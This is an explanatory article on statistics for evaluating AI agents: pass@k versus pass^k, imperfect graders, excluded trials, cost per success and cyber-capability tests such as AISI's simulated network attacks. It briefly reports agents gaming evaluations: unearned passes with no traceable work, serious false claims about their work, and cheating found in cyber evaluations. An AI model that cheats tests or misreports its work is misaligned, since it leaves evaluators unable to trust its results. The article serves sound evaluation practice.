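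Counting crashes as failures makes sense when the evaluator is testing a whole service, including its servers. To measure the agent alone, the evaluator should exclude a trial only when something outside the agent caused the failure, and should write the exclusion rule before anyone sees the verdicts. A trial still counts as a failure if the agent fills the disk or exhausts its budget.

Excluding trials because of infrastructure failures can introduce bias if those failures are more common in some kinds of trial than in others. Suppose half of an agent's trials take a short route and succeed, and the other half take a long route and fail. If the server crashes in half of the long trials, excluding the crashed trials leaves 50 successes and 25 failures out of every 100 original trials. The success rate then appears to be 67% when it is really 50%. Replacement trials would restore the sample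 size but not remove the bias, because long trials would still crash more often.

Sediqin and colleagues sort failed runs by how each one ended, its transcript and its usage counts. Signs of an infrastructure failure include exhausted credit, a dead test machine and no tool calls. They exclude infrastructure failures before calculating results. An agent that refuses a task may also make no tool calls, so a person should read the transcript before excluding a run for that reason.

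### How many passes hold up

Sediqin and colleagues also used saved transcripts and repeated runs to check whether recorded passes could be trusted. A pass had to meet four conditions:

- The original grader gives a pass again when it runs on the saved output.
- The transcript shows where the answer came from, such as a calculation or a file the agent read.
- The agent did not make a serious false claim about its work.
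- Five repeated runs all stay in the same score band (pass, partial or fail).

They tested five agents on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and applied the same checks to published Terminal-Bench runs from five agents. The table shows how many recorded passes remained as they added conditions.

| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
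| Grader gives a pass again | 50 | 156 |
| Repeated runs also agree | 34 | 90 |
| All four conditions met | 19 (23%) | 76 (42%) |

Of the 34 passes lost at the first step on Agents' Last Exam, 23 became failures when the grader ran again. The researchers couldn't check the other 11, mostly because the graders for those tasks don't work offline. Leaving out all the passes on tasks with such graders raises the share meeting every condition from 23% to 26%.

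The other 77% of passes were not necessarily false, because a real success fails the fourth condition if the agent can't repeat it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five repeated runs, but passed only 12 all five times. On Terminal-Bench, passes failed the checks mainly because results were unstable.

Stable results don't show that an agent earned its passes. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol had the most stable results of the five agents, with only 9 of 50 tasks changing score band, but the researchers found no traceable work behind 10 of its 21 passes. For Claude Opus 5, they found no traceable work behind 1 of 22.

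The checks also have gaps. They detected 36 of 38 answers that the researchers planted without any supporting calculation, but only 2 of 45 when a program run by the agent wrote the planted answer. The stability check tests only whether the repeated runs agree with each other, and one of the 19 passes that met all four conditions came from a task on which all five repeated runs scored zero.

### Checks to make, in order

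1. **Read every lone success.** If the grader passes 2% of failed trials, an environment the agent never solves has a 27% chance of showing exactly one pass in 20 trials. With a perfect grader, an environment with p = 0.05 has a 38% chance of the same result. The counts alone can't distinguish the two, but the transcript often can.
2. **Read every lone failure in an otherwise perfect row.** Look for a correct answer that the grader rejected, a vague instruction or a crash. For an agent like Agent A with 2% errors of both kinds, 100 environments with five trials each would produce about nine lone results, so these first two checks need not take long. Also read a random sample of the other trials. Correcting only lone results would make the agent look more consistent and leave other errors in place.
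3. **Run a reference solution and a do-nothing agent in every environment.** If the reference solution fails, the environment or grader needs repair. If the do-nothing agent passes, the task may need a stricter goal, such as explaining to the customer why a change is impossible. These runs can reveal errors that recur in every trial, which the first two checks may miss.
4. **Report excluded trials.** Give the number and cause for each environment, and calculate the scores both with those trials excluded and with them counted as failures. If dropping an entire environment changes M, publish the scores with and without it.

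Some faulty tasks can be found and fixed before the main test. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) runs several agents on each new task and reads the transcripts for shortcuts and for questions with more than one reasonable answer. It redesigns any task that has either problem.

When there are too many lone successes to read, an evaluator can also report the share of environments with at least two passes. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) does this for image generators, where an automatic checker sometimes accepts a wrong image. With 20 trials and a 2% false-pass rate, requiring two passes reduces the chance of counting an unsolved environment as solved from 33% to 6%. It also misses more real successes. With a perfect grader, an environment with p = 0.1 would count as solved 61% of the time instead of 88%.

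## Choosing and reporting a measure for a decision

The choice of measure depends mostly on what a failed attempt costs. The table pairs common decisions with the measures that suit them.

| Decision | Measure |
|---|---|
| Whether to give the agent varied requests, with one attempt at each | Mean success rate, weighted by how often each kind of request arrives |
| Whether to let it repeat irreversible work unattended | pass^k, and the success rate in the weakest environments |
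| Whether to let it retry until a checker accepts the result | pass@k, corrected for the checker's errors |
| Whether to use it to look for faults and merge the findings | Goal completeness over the planned number of trials |
| Which of several agents is cheapest | Cost per success |
| Whether it might have a dangerous capability | Comprehensiveness, with an upper bound on p wherever it never succeeded |

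The mean is enough for the first decision because each request gets one attempt. If 70% of the requests are password resets, the password-reset environments should get 70% of the weight.

### Work that cannot be undone

An agent that pays suppliers overnight has one chance at each payment, and nobody sees a mistake until the money is gone. The relevant k is the number of payments the company needs to go right in a row. An agent that gets 99% of payments right has an 82% chance of making 20 without an error.

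The same agent can do both reversible and irreversible work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into twelve classes, largely by how easy they are to reverse. A draft email is fully reversible and a note in an internal system is reversible, but a completed payment or a regulatory filing is not.

Restoring the agent to an earlier point may not help. Wang and colleagues warn that in current systems for doing this, the agent can repeat actions it had already completed, including payments. Ordinary software prevents duplicates by attaching a key to each request, but an agent writes its request afresh each time, so the key may not match.

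They also had a language model examine 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. It judged that restoring the agents to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. It attributed another 56 to a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again.

An average success rate can be high even when failures in one environment do most of the damage. Suppose an agent handles 950 balance enquiries a month with a 99% success rate and 50 transfers with a 90% success rate. Its overall success rate is 98.6%. If a wrong balance costs the company $5 and a wrong transfer costs $5,000, errors cost about $48 a month on enquiries and $25,000 on transfers. The company should use only the transfer results to decide whether to let the agent handle transfers.

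The lowest observed success rate is often the lowest partly by chance, so the evaluator should rerun the environments where the agent did worst and estimate their success rates from the new trials only.

Some work needs more reliability than trials can demonstrate. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 trials without a dangerous failure. A company can instead limit the damage a failure can do, for example by setting a payment cap that the agent cannot change.

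### Floors instead of one score

Companies often want a single number for each agent, but combining several measures lets a strength in one make up for a weakness in another. Suppose one agent scores 95% for task success, 95% for consistency and 60% for following the rules, and a second scores 80% on all three. The first has the higher average, 83% against 80%, even though it breaks the rules twice as often.

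Hsu and colleagues propose keeping the measures separate and setting a minimum, or floor, for each before the runs begin. An agent that misses a safety floor doesn't qualify, however high its average task performance. With a floor of 75% on each measure, only the second agent would pass. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average.

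The financial-services proposal, a working draft from September 2026, treats repeated success as one of several measures. Others include how often the agent attempts prohibited actions and whether it notices that a request is outside its job. A new model version can invalidate the result.

An agent can miss a floor by chance when its true success rate is high enough, or clear one when its true rate is too low. Suppose a bank requires an observed success rate of at least 90% in each of ten environments, with 20 trials in each. An agent with a true rate of 95% in every environment would miss at least one floor 54% of the time. An agent with a true rate of 80% in one environment would clear the floor there 21% of the time. More trials reduce both errors. The bank should also decide beforehand whether the floor applies to the observed rate or to the lower confidence bound, which is a much stricter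 test.

### Retries with an imperfect checker

Pass@k suits tasks where failed attempts do no harm and someone can recognise a success. A mathematician who asks an agent for a formal proof can run the result through a proof checker, which accepts only correct proofs. If one attempt in 20 works, the mathematician can keep running the agent until a proof passes.

Most checkers sometimes accept wrong results. Let e be the share of failed attempts that the checker accepts, and suppose it accepts every success. If the user retries until the checker accepts something, the accepted result is correct with probability

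p / (p + (1 − p)e).

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept something, but they don't make the accepted result more likely to be correct. The table shows what happens when p and e are both 5%.

| Attempts allowed | pass@k | User gets a correct result | User gets a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 21% | 20% |
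| 20 | 64% | 45% | 42% |
| No limit | 100% | 51% | 49% |

A checker that rejects some correct results does less damage, because the user can run more attempts until it accepts one.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit on short programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, which first appeared as *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They used each problem's standard tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to find out which accepted programs worked.

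Programs that passed the standard tests failed the hidden ones more often when they came from weaker models. Several models would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, even with unlimited attempts. The formula predicts this pattern even if the checker is equally strict with every model, because a lower p means that a larger share of the accepted programs is wrong. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests.

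Those models are now old, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between a model's accuracy and its false passes on both original benchmarks and on a third, CodeContests. Even so, most studies of picking the best of several attempts assume an accurate checker, which people rarely have, according to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025).

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts a user should allow when a wrong program does harm. They gave each accepted program a value of 1 if it was correct and a penalty of between 0 and 8 if it was wrong. The best limit was often below ten attempts, even if attempts were free. For some weak models and high penalties, the best limit was zero.

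The best limit is so low because some environments are easy and others are hard. Suppose p is 50% in half of the environments and 1% in the rest, the checker accepts 5% of failures, and a correct result gains 1 point while a wrong one loses 4. After two attempts, the easy environments are mostly finished, so further attempts go mainly to the hard ones, where an accepted result is usually wrong. The average gain per environment peaks at 0.11 points with a limit of two attempts, and a limit of 20 gives an average loss of 0.74 points.

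A result that passes only after many failures therefore deserves more suspicion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for the share of passes that are false when the checker's overall pass rate is known. If the checker accepts 2% of wrong answers, about 2% of passes are false when half of all attempts pass, and 39% are false when only one attempt in 20 passes. Human experts who rechecked accepted answers to mathematics problems found that the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts the model had needed. Language models that rechecked the answers underestimated the share of false passes.

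Adding a second checker can help more than adding attempts. If p is 5% and each checker accepts 5% of failures, requiring both to accept a result would raise the accuracy of accepted results from 51% to 95%, provided the checkers make mistakes independently. Two sets of tests that miss the same bug would not give this improvement.

A person who approves an agent's work is also an imperfect checker. Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring this by occasionally inserting harmless but incorrect proposals and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the logs show that a reviewer approves everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as working without approval. An evaluator should do the same and judge that agent by its reliability instead of its pass@k.

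### Cost per success

When several agents can do a job, the cheapest isn't necessarily the one with the lowest price per attempt. The cost per success is

total cost of all attempts ÷ total number of successes.

The cost per success should include failed attempts. If each trial costs $2, Agents A, B and C each spend $100 on 50 trials and produce 25 successes, or $4 per success. The evaluator should divide the total cost by the total number of successes, not average the cost per success across environments. For Agent A, an average over the five environments it solves would be $2 per success, which leaves out the $50 spent on the others.

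The total cost should also include checking and repairs. If a person spends $3 worth of time checking each result, the cost per success rises from $4 to $10.

The figure also depends on when the user stops. Someone who needs each job done once would stop at the first success. With a limit of five attempts per job, Agent A would complete five jobs with one attempt each and waste 25 attempts on the others, at a cost of $12 per success. Agent B has the same mean and the same price per trial, but if its observed rates are its true ones, it would complete between nine and ten jobs on average, at just over $4 each.

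### Is pass@k misleading for deployed agents?

Wattamwar and colleagues call pass@k "dangerously misleading" for agents in production, where they expect an agent to work the first time without supervision. They accept it as a measure of the best a base model can do, but recommend pass^k for deployed agents.

Their objection to pass@k is right for an agent that books flights, since a customer can't keep the one correct booking out of three and ignore the rest. It doesn't apply to a deployed coding agent that works on a separate copy of the code and has good tests, because its user can discard the failures. Unlike pass^k, pass@k measures whether someone who can retry and check will end up with a working result.

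Pass^k can mislead in the same way if someone uses it to judge how often an agent succeeds at the first attempt. An agent with p = 0.8 has a pass^3 of 51%, but a customer who makes one request has an 80% chance of success. The mean success rate is the right measure for this purpose.

Pass@k reflects what users will get only if they can pick out a successful attempt as well as the benchmark's grader, which usually has an answer key or hidden tests. Few users can, so a developer who publishes pass@k for a deployed agent should also publish how often the agent delivers a correct result when the checker available to users chooses among the attempts.

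### Dangerous capabilities

Evaluators who test whether an agent could help with a cyberattack disagree more about how attackers work than about the formulas. The case for comprehensiveness is that a determined attacker can retry and needs only one success. Attempts can also be cheap. The Decoder reports that one attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $1.19 each, 100 attempts cost $119, and an agent that succeeded 3% of the time would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

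The attacker's pass@k also determines how long a defence can hold. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the defence stops it with probability 1 − p, and it stops k independent attacks in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so

attacker's pass@k + defender's pass^k = 1.

The same is true of averages over many networks. A defence that stops 99% of attacks has a 90% chance of stopping ten attacks in a row, but only a 0.004% chance of stopping 1,000. An evaluator who wants to know whether a defence is dependable should therefore look at the attacker's comprehensiveness.

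The case for reliability is that many attackers don't get unlimited attempts. A failed attack may alert the defenders, who can then block the attacker or repair the weakness. If each failed attempt ends the attack with probability d, an attacker who otherwise keeps trying succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d).

This is the formula for an imperfect checker with d in place of e. With p at 10%, the attacker eventually succeeds 69% of the time if the defenders notice 5% of failures, but 18% if they notice half.

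Long operations also need reliability at each step. An agent that completes each of 32 steps 95% of the time finishes all of them only 19% of the time if it can't retry a step, but 92% of the time if it can retry each failed step once. An evaluator needs to know which steps allow a retry before deciding which measure describes the threat.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt. Three successes in 10 attempts give a pass@5 of 92% and a pass^2 of 7%. The model would be a serious threat to a similar network if the attacker could retry unnoticed, but a poor choice for an attacker who had to succeed twice in a row. The average number of steps also matters, because a skilled person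 might be able to finish an attack that the agent left incomplete.

Developers and outside evaluators use both kinds of measure. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 narrow security challenges at least once, a measure of comprehensiveness. For a set of longer scenarios, the paper reports an average success rate of 59%, a measure of reliability, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers need to know the number of attempts to interpret the 20 of 22, but not to interpret the 59%.

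AISI also estimates the length of security tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate. It calls this 80% reliability, in METR's sense of a required success rate. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the task length was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

OpenAI's threshold for a "Critical" cybersecurity capability doesn't specify a success rate or a number of attempts. One way to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. "Many" refers to the number of systems, so the wording is closer to comprehensiveness than to reliability. OpenAI treated an upcoming model with extra caution because it could not rule out this level after early tests. Ruling out a capability requires an upper bound on p, which an average success rate doesn't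 provide.

### Two published security tests

In a 2026 update, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on nine simulated networks. With only standard tools, the model succeeded in 2 of 5 trials on one of them. On five of the nine networks, it could not make meaningful progress without a specialised toolkit from the Carnegie Mellon project described earlier.

On the first network, two successes in five trials give a mean of 40%, a pass@3 of 90% and a pass^2 of 10%. With only five trials, the exact 95% confidence interval for p, the probability of success on a single trial, runs from 5% to 85%. Across the nine networks, comprehensiveness without the toolkit is at most 4 of 9, or 44%. Anthropic notes that the networks had no active defences.

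AISI published a very different result in December 2026. Its Zero Energy test is a single simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The two newer models were therefore highly reliable in this environment. With 95% confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of success is above 78% and GPT-6 Astra's is above 76%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. AISI's phrase "every completed run" excludes that run, which is reasonable if the problem had nothing to do with the model. Counting it as a failure would reduce GPT-6 Astra's lower bound from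 76% to 66%.

More runs on this network would not show how many other networks the models could break into, because M is 1. The conditions also favoured the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

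The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Since every completed run succeeded, the cost per success is the mean cost of a run. A few expensive runs could put the mean well above the median, so the published figures don't give the cost per success.

### Why "never solved" is weak evidence

A test with no successes shows only that the agent didn't succeed under the test's conditions. After five failures, p could still be as high as 45%, and an attacker with a larger budget could then have a good chance of success.

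AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use in each trial changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. If every trial stops before the agent could have finished, its measured success rate will be zero whether there are five trials or 100.

A different harness can turn failures into successes. In Anthropic's tests, an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, gave up attacking a network with standard tools but stole data from it with a different toolkit. An attacker may have better tools than the evaluator.

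Finally, the result applies only to the model version tested. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, no earlier model had completed AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, but an updated version of Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The updated version also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the previous version. Two versions with the same true success rate would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time, so the improvement on The Last Ones is uncertain.

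An evaluator can strengthen a finding of "never solved" by running more trials, raising the limits until results stop improving, trying the best available tools and checking how far each attempt got. An agent that always fails at the first step is probably further from success than one that often reaches the last. A lone success also needs checking for cheating, which AISI has found in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

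### A report for Agent C

A useful report gives the count for every environment, so that readers can calculate the measure that fits their decision. The example below gives the details for Agent C, whose invented trials cost $2 each. It adds one invented crash to show how to report an exclusion.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Agent** | Exact model version, prompts, harness, tools and temperature |
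| **Environments (M)** | 10, drawn at random from the jobs the agent would do |
| **Trials in each (n)** | 5, each with a fresh agent, no memory and a full reset |
| **Budget** | At most 50 tool calls per trial; $100 in total |
| **Criterion** | Every goal met in the final state, as checked by a program |
| **Successes, environments 1 to 10** | 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| **Mean success rate** | 50% (95% interval 22% to 78%) |
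| **Reliability, pass^2** | 36% (7% to 65%) |
| **Reliability, pass^5** | 20% (3% to 56%) |
| **Chance of at least one success, pass@2** | 64% (35% to 93%) |
| **Comprehensiveness over five trials, pass@5** | 80% (44% to 97%) |
| **Weakest environments** | 9 and 10, with no successes; p could be as high as 45% in each |
| **Floor, set before the trials** | At least 4 successes in every environment; missed in 6 of 10 |
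| **Cost per success** | $4, not counting human review |
| **Exclusions** | One trial in environment 4, replaced after the server crashed before the agent started |
| **Scores if the crash counts as a failure** | Mean 49%, pass^2 34%, pass@2 63%; pass^5 and pass@5 unchanged |
| **Verdicts checked by hand** | The single successes in environments 7 and 8, the single failures in 3 and 4, and a random sample of the rest |

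The intervals apply to jobs similar to these ten environments. For the ten environments alone, the interval for the mean would be about 41% to 59%. The intervals for the mean and for k = 2 come from the spread of the environment scores and are only approximate because there are just ten scores. At k = 5, each environment scores either 0 or 1, so the evaluator can use the exact method for counts.

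A company could use this report to reject Agent C for unattended payments, since the agent missed the floor in six environments. A programmer with good tests might still use it, because it succeeded in eight of the ten environments within five attempts. Nobody could use the report to rule out a dangerous capability in any of the ten, including the two where the agent never succeeded.
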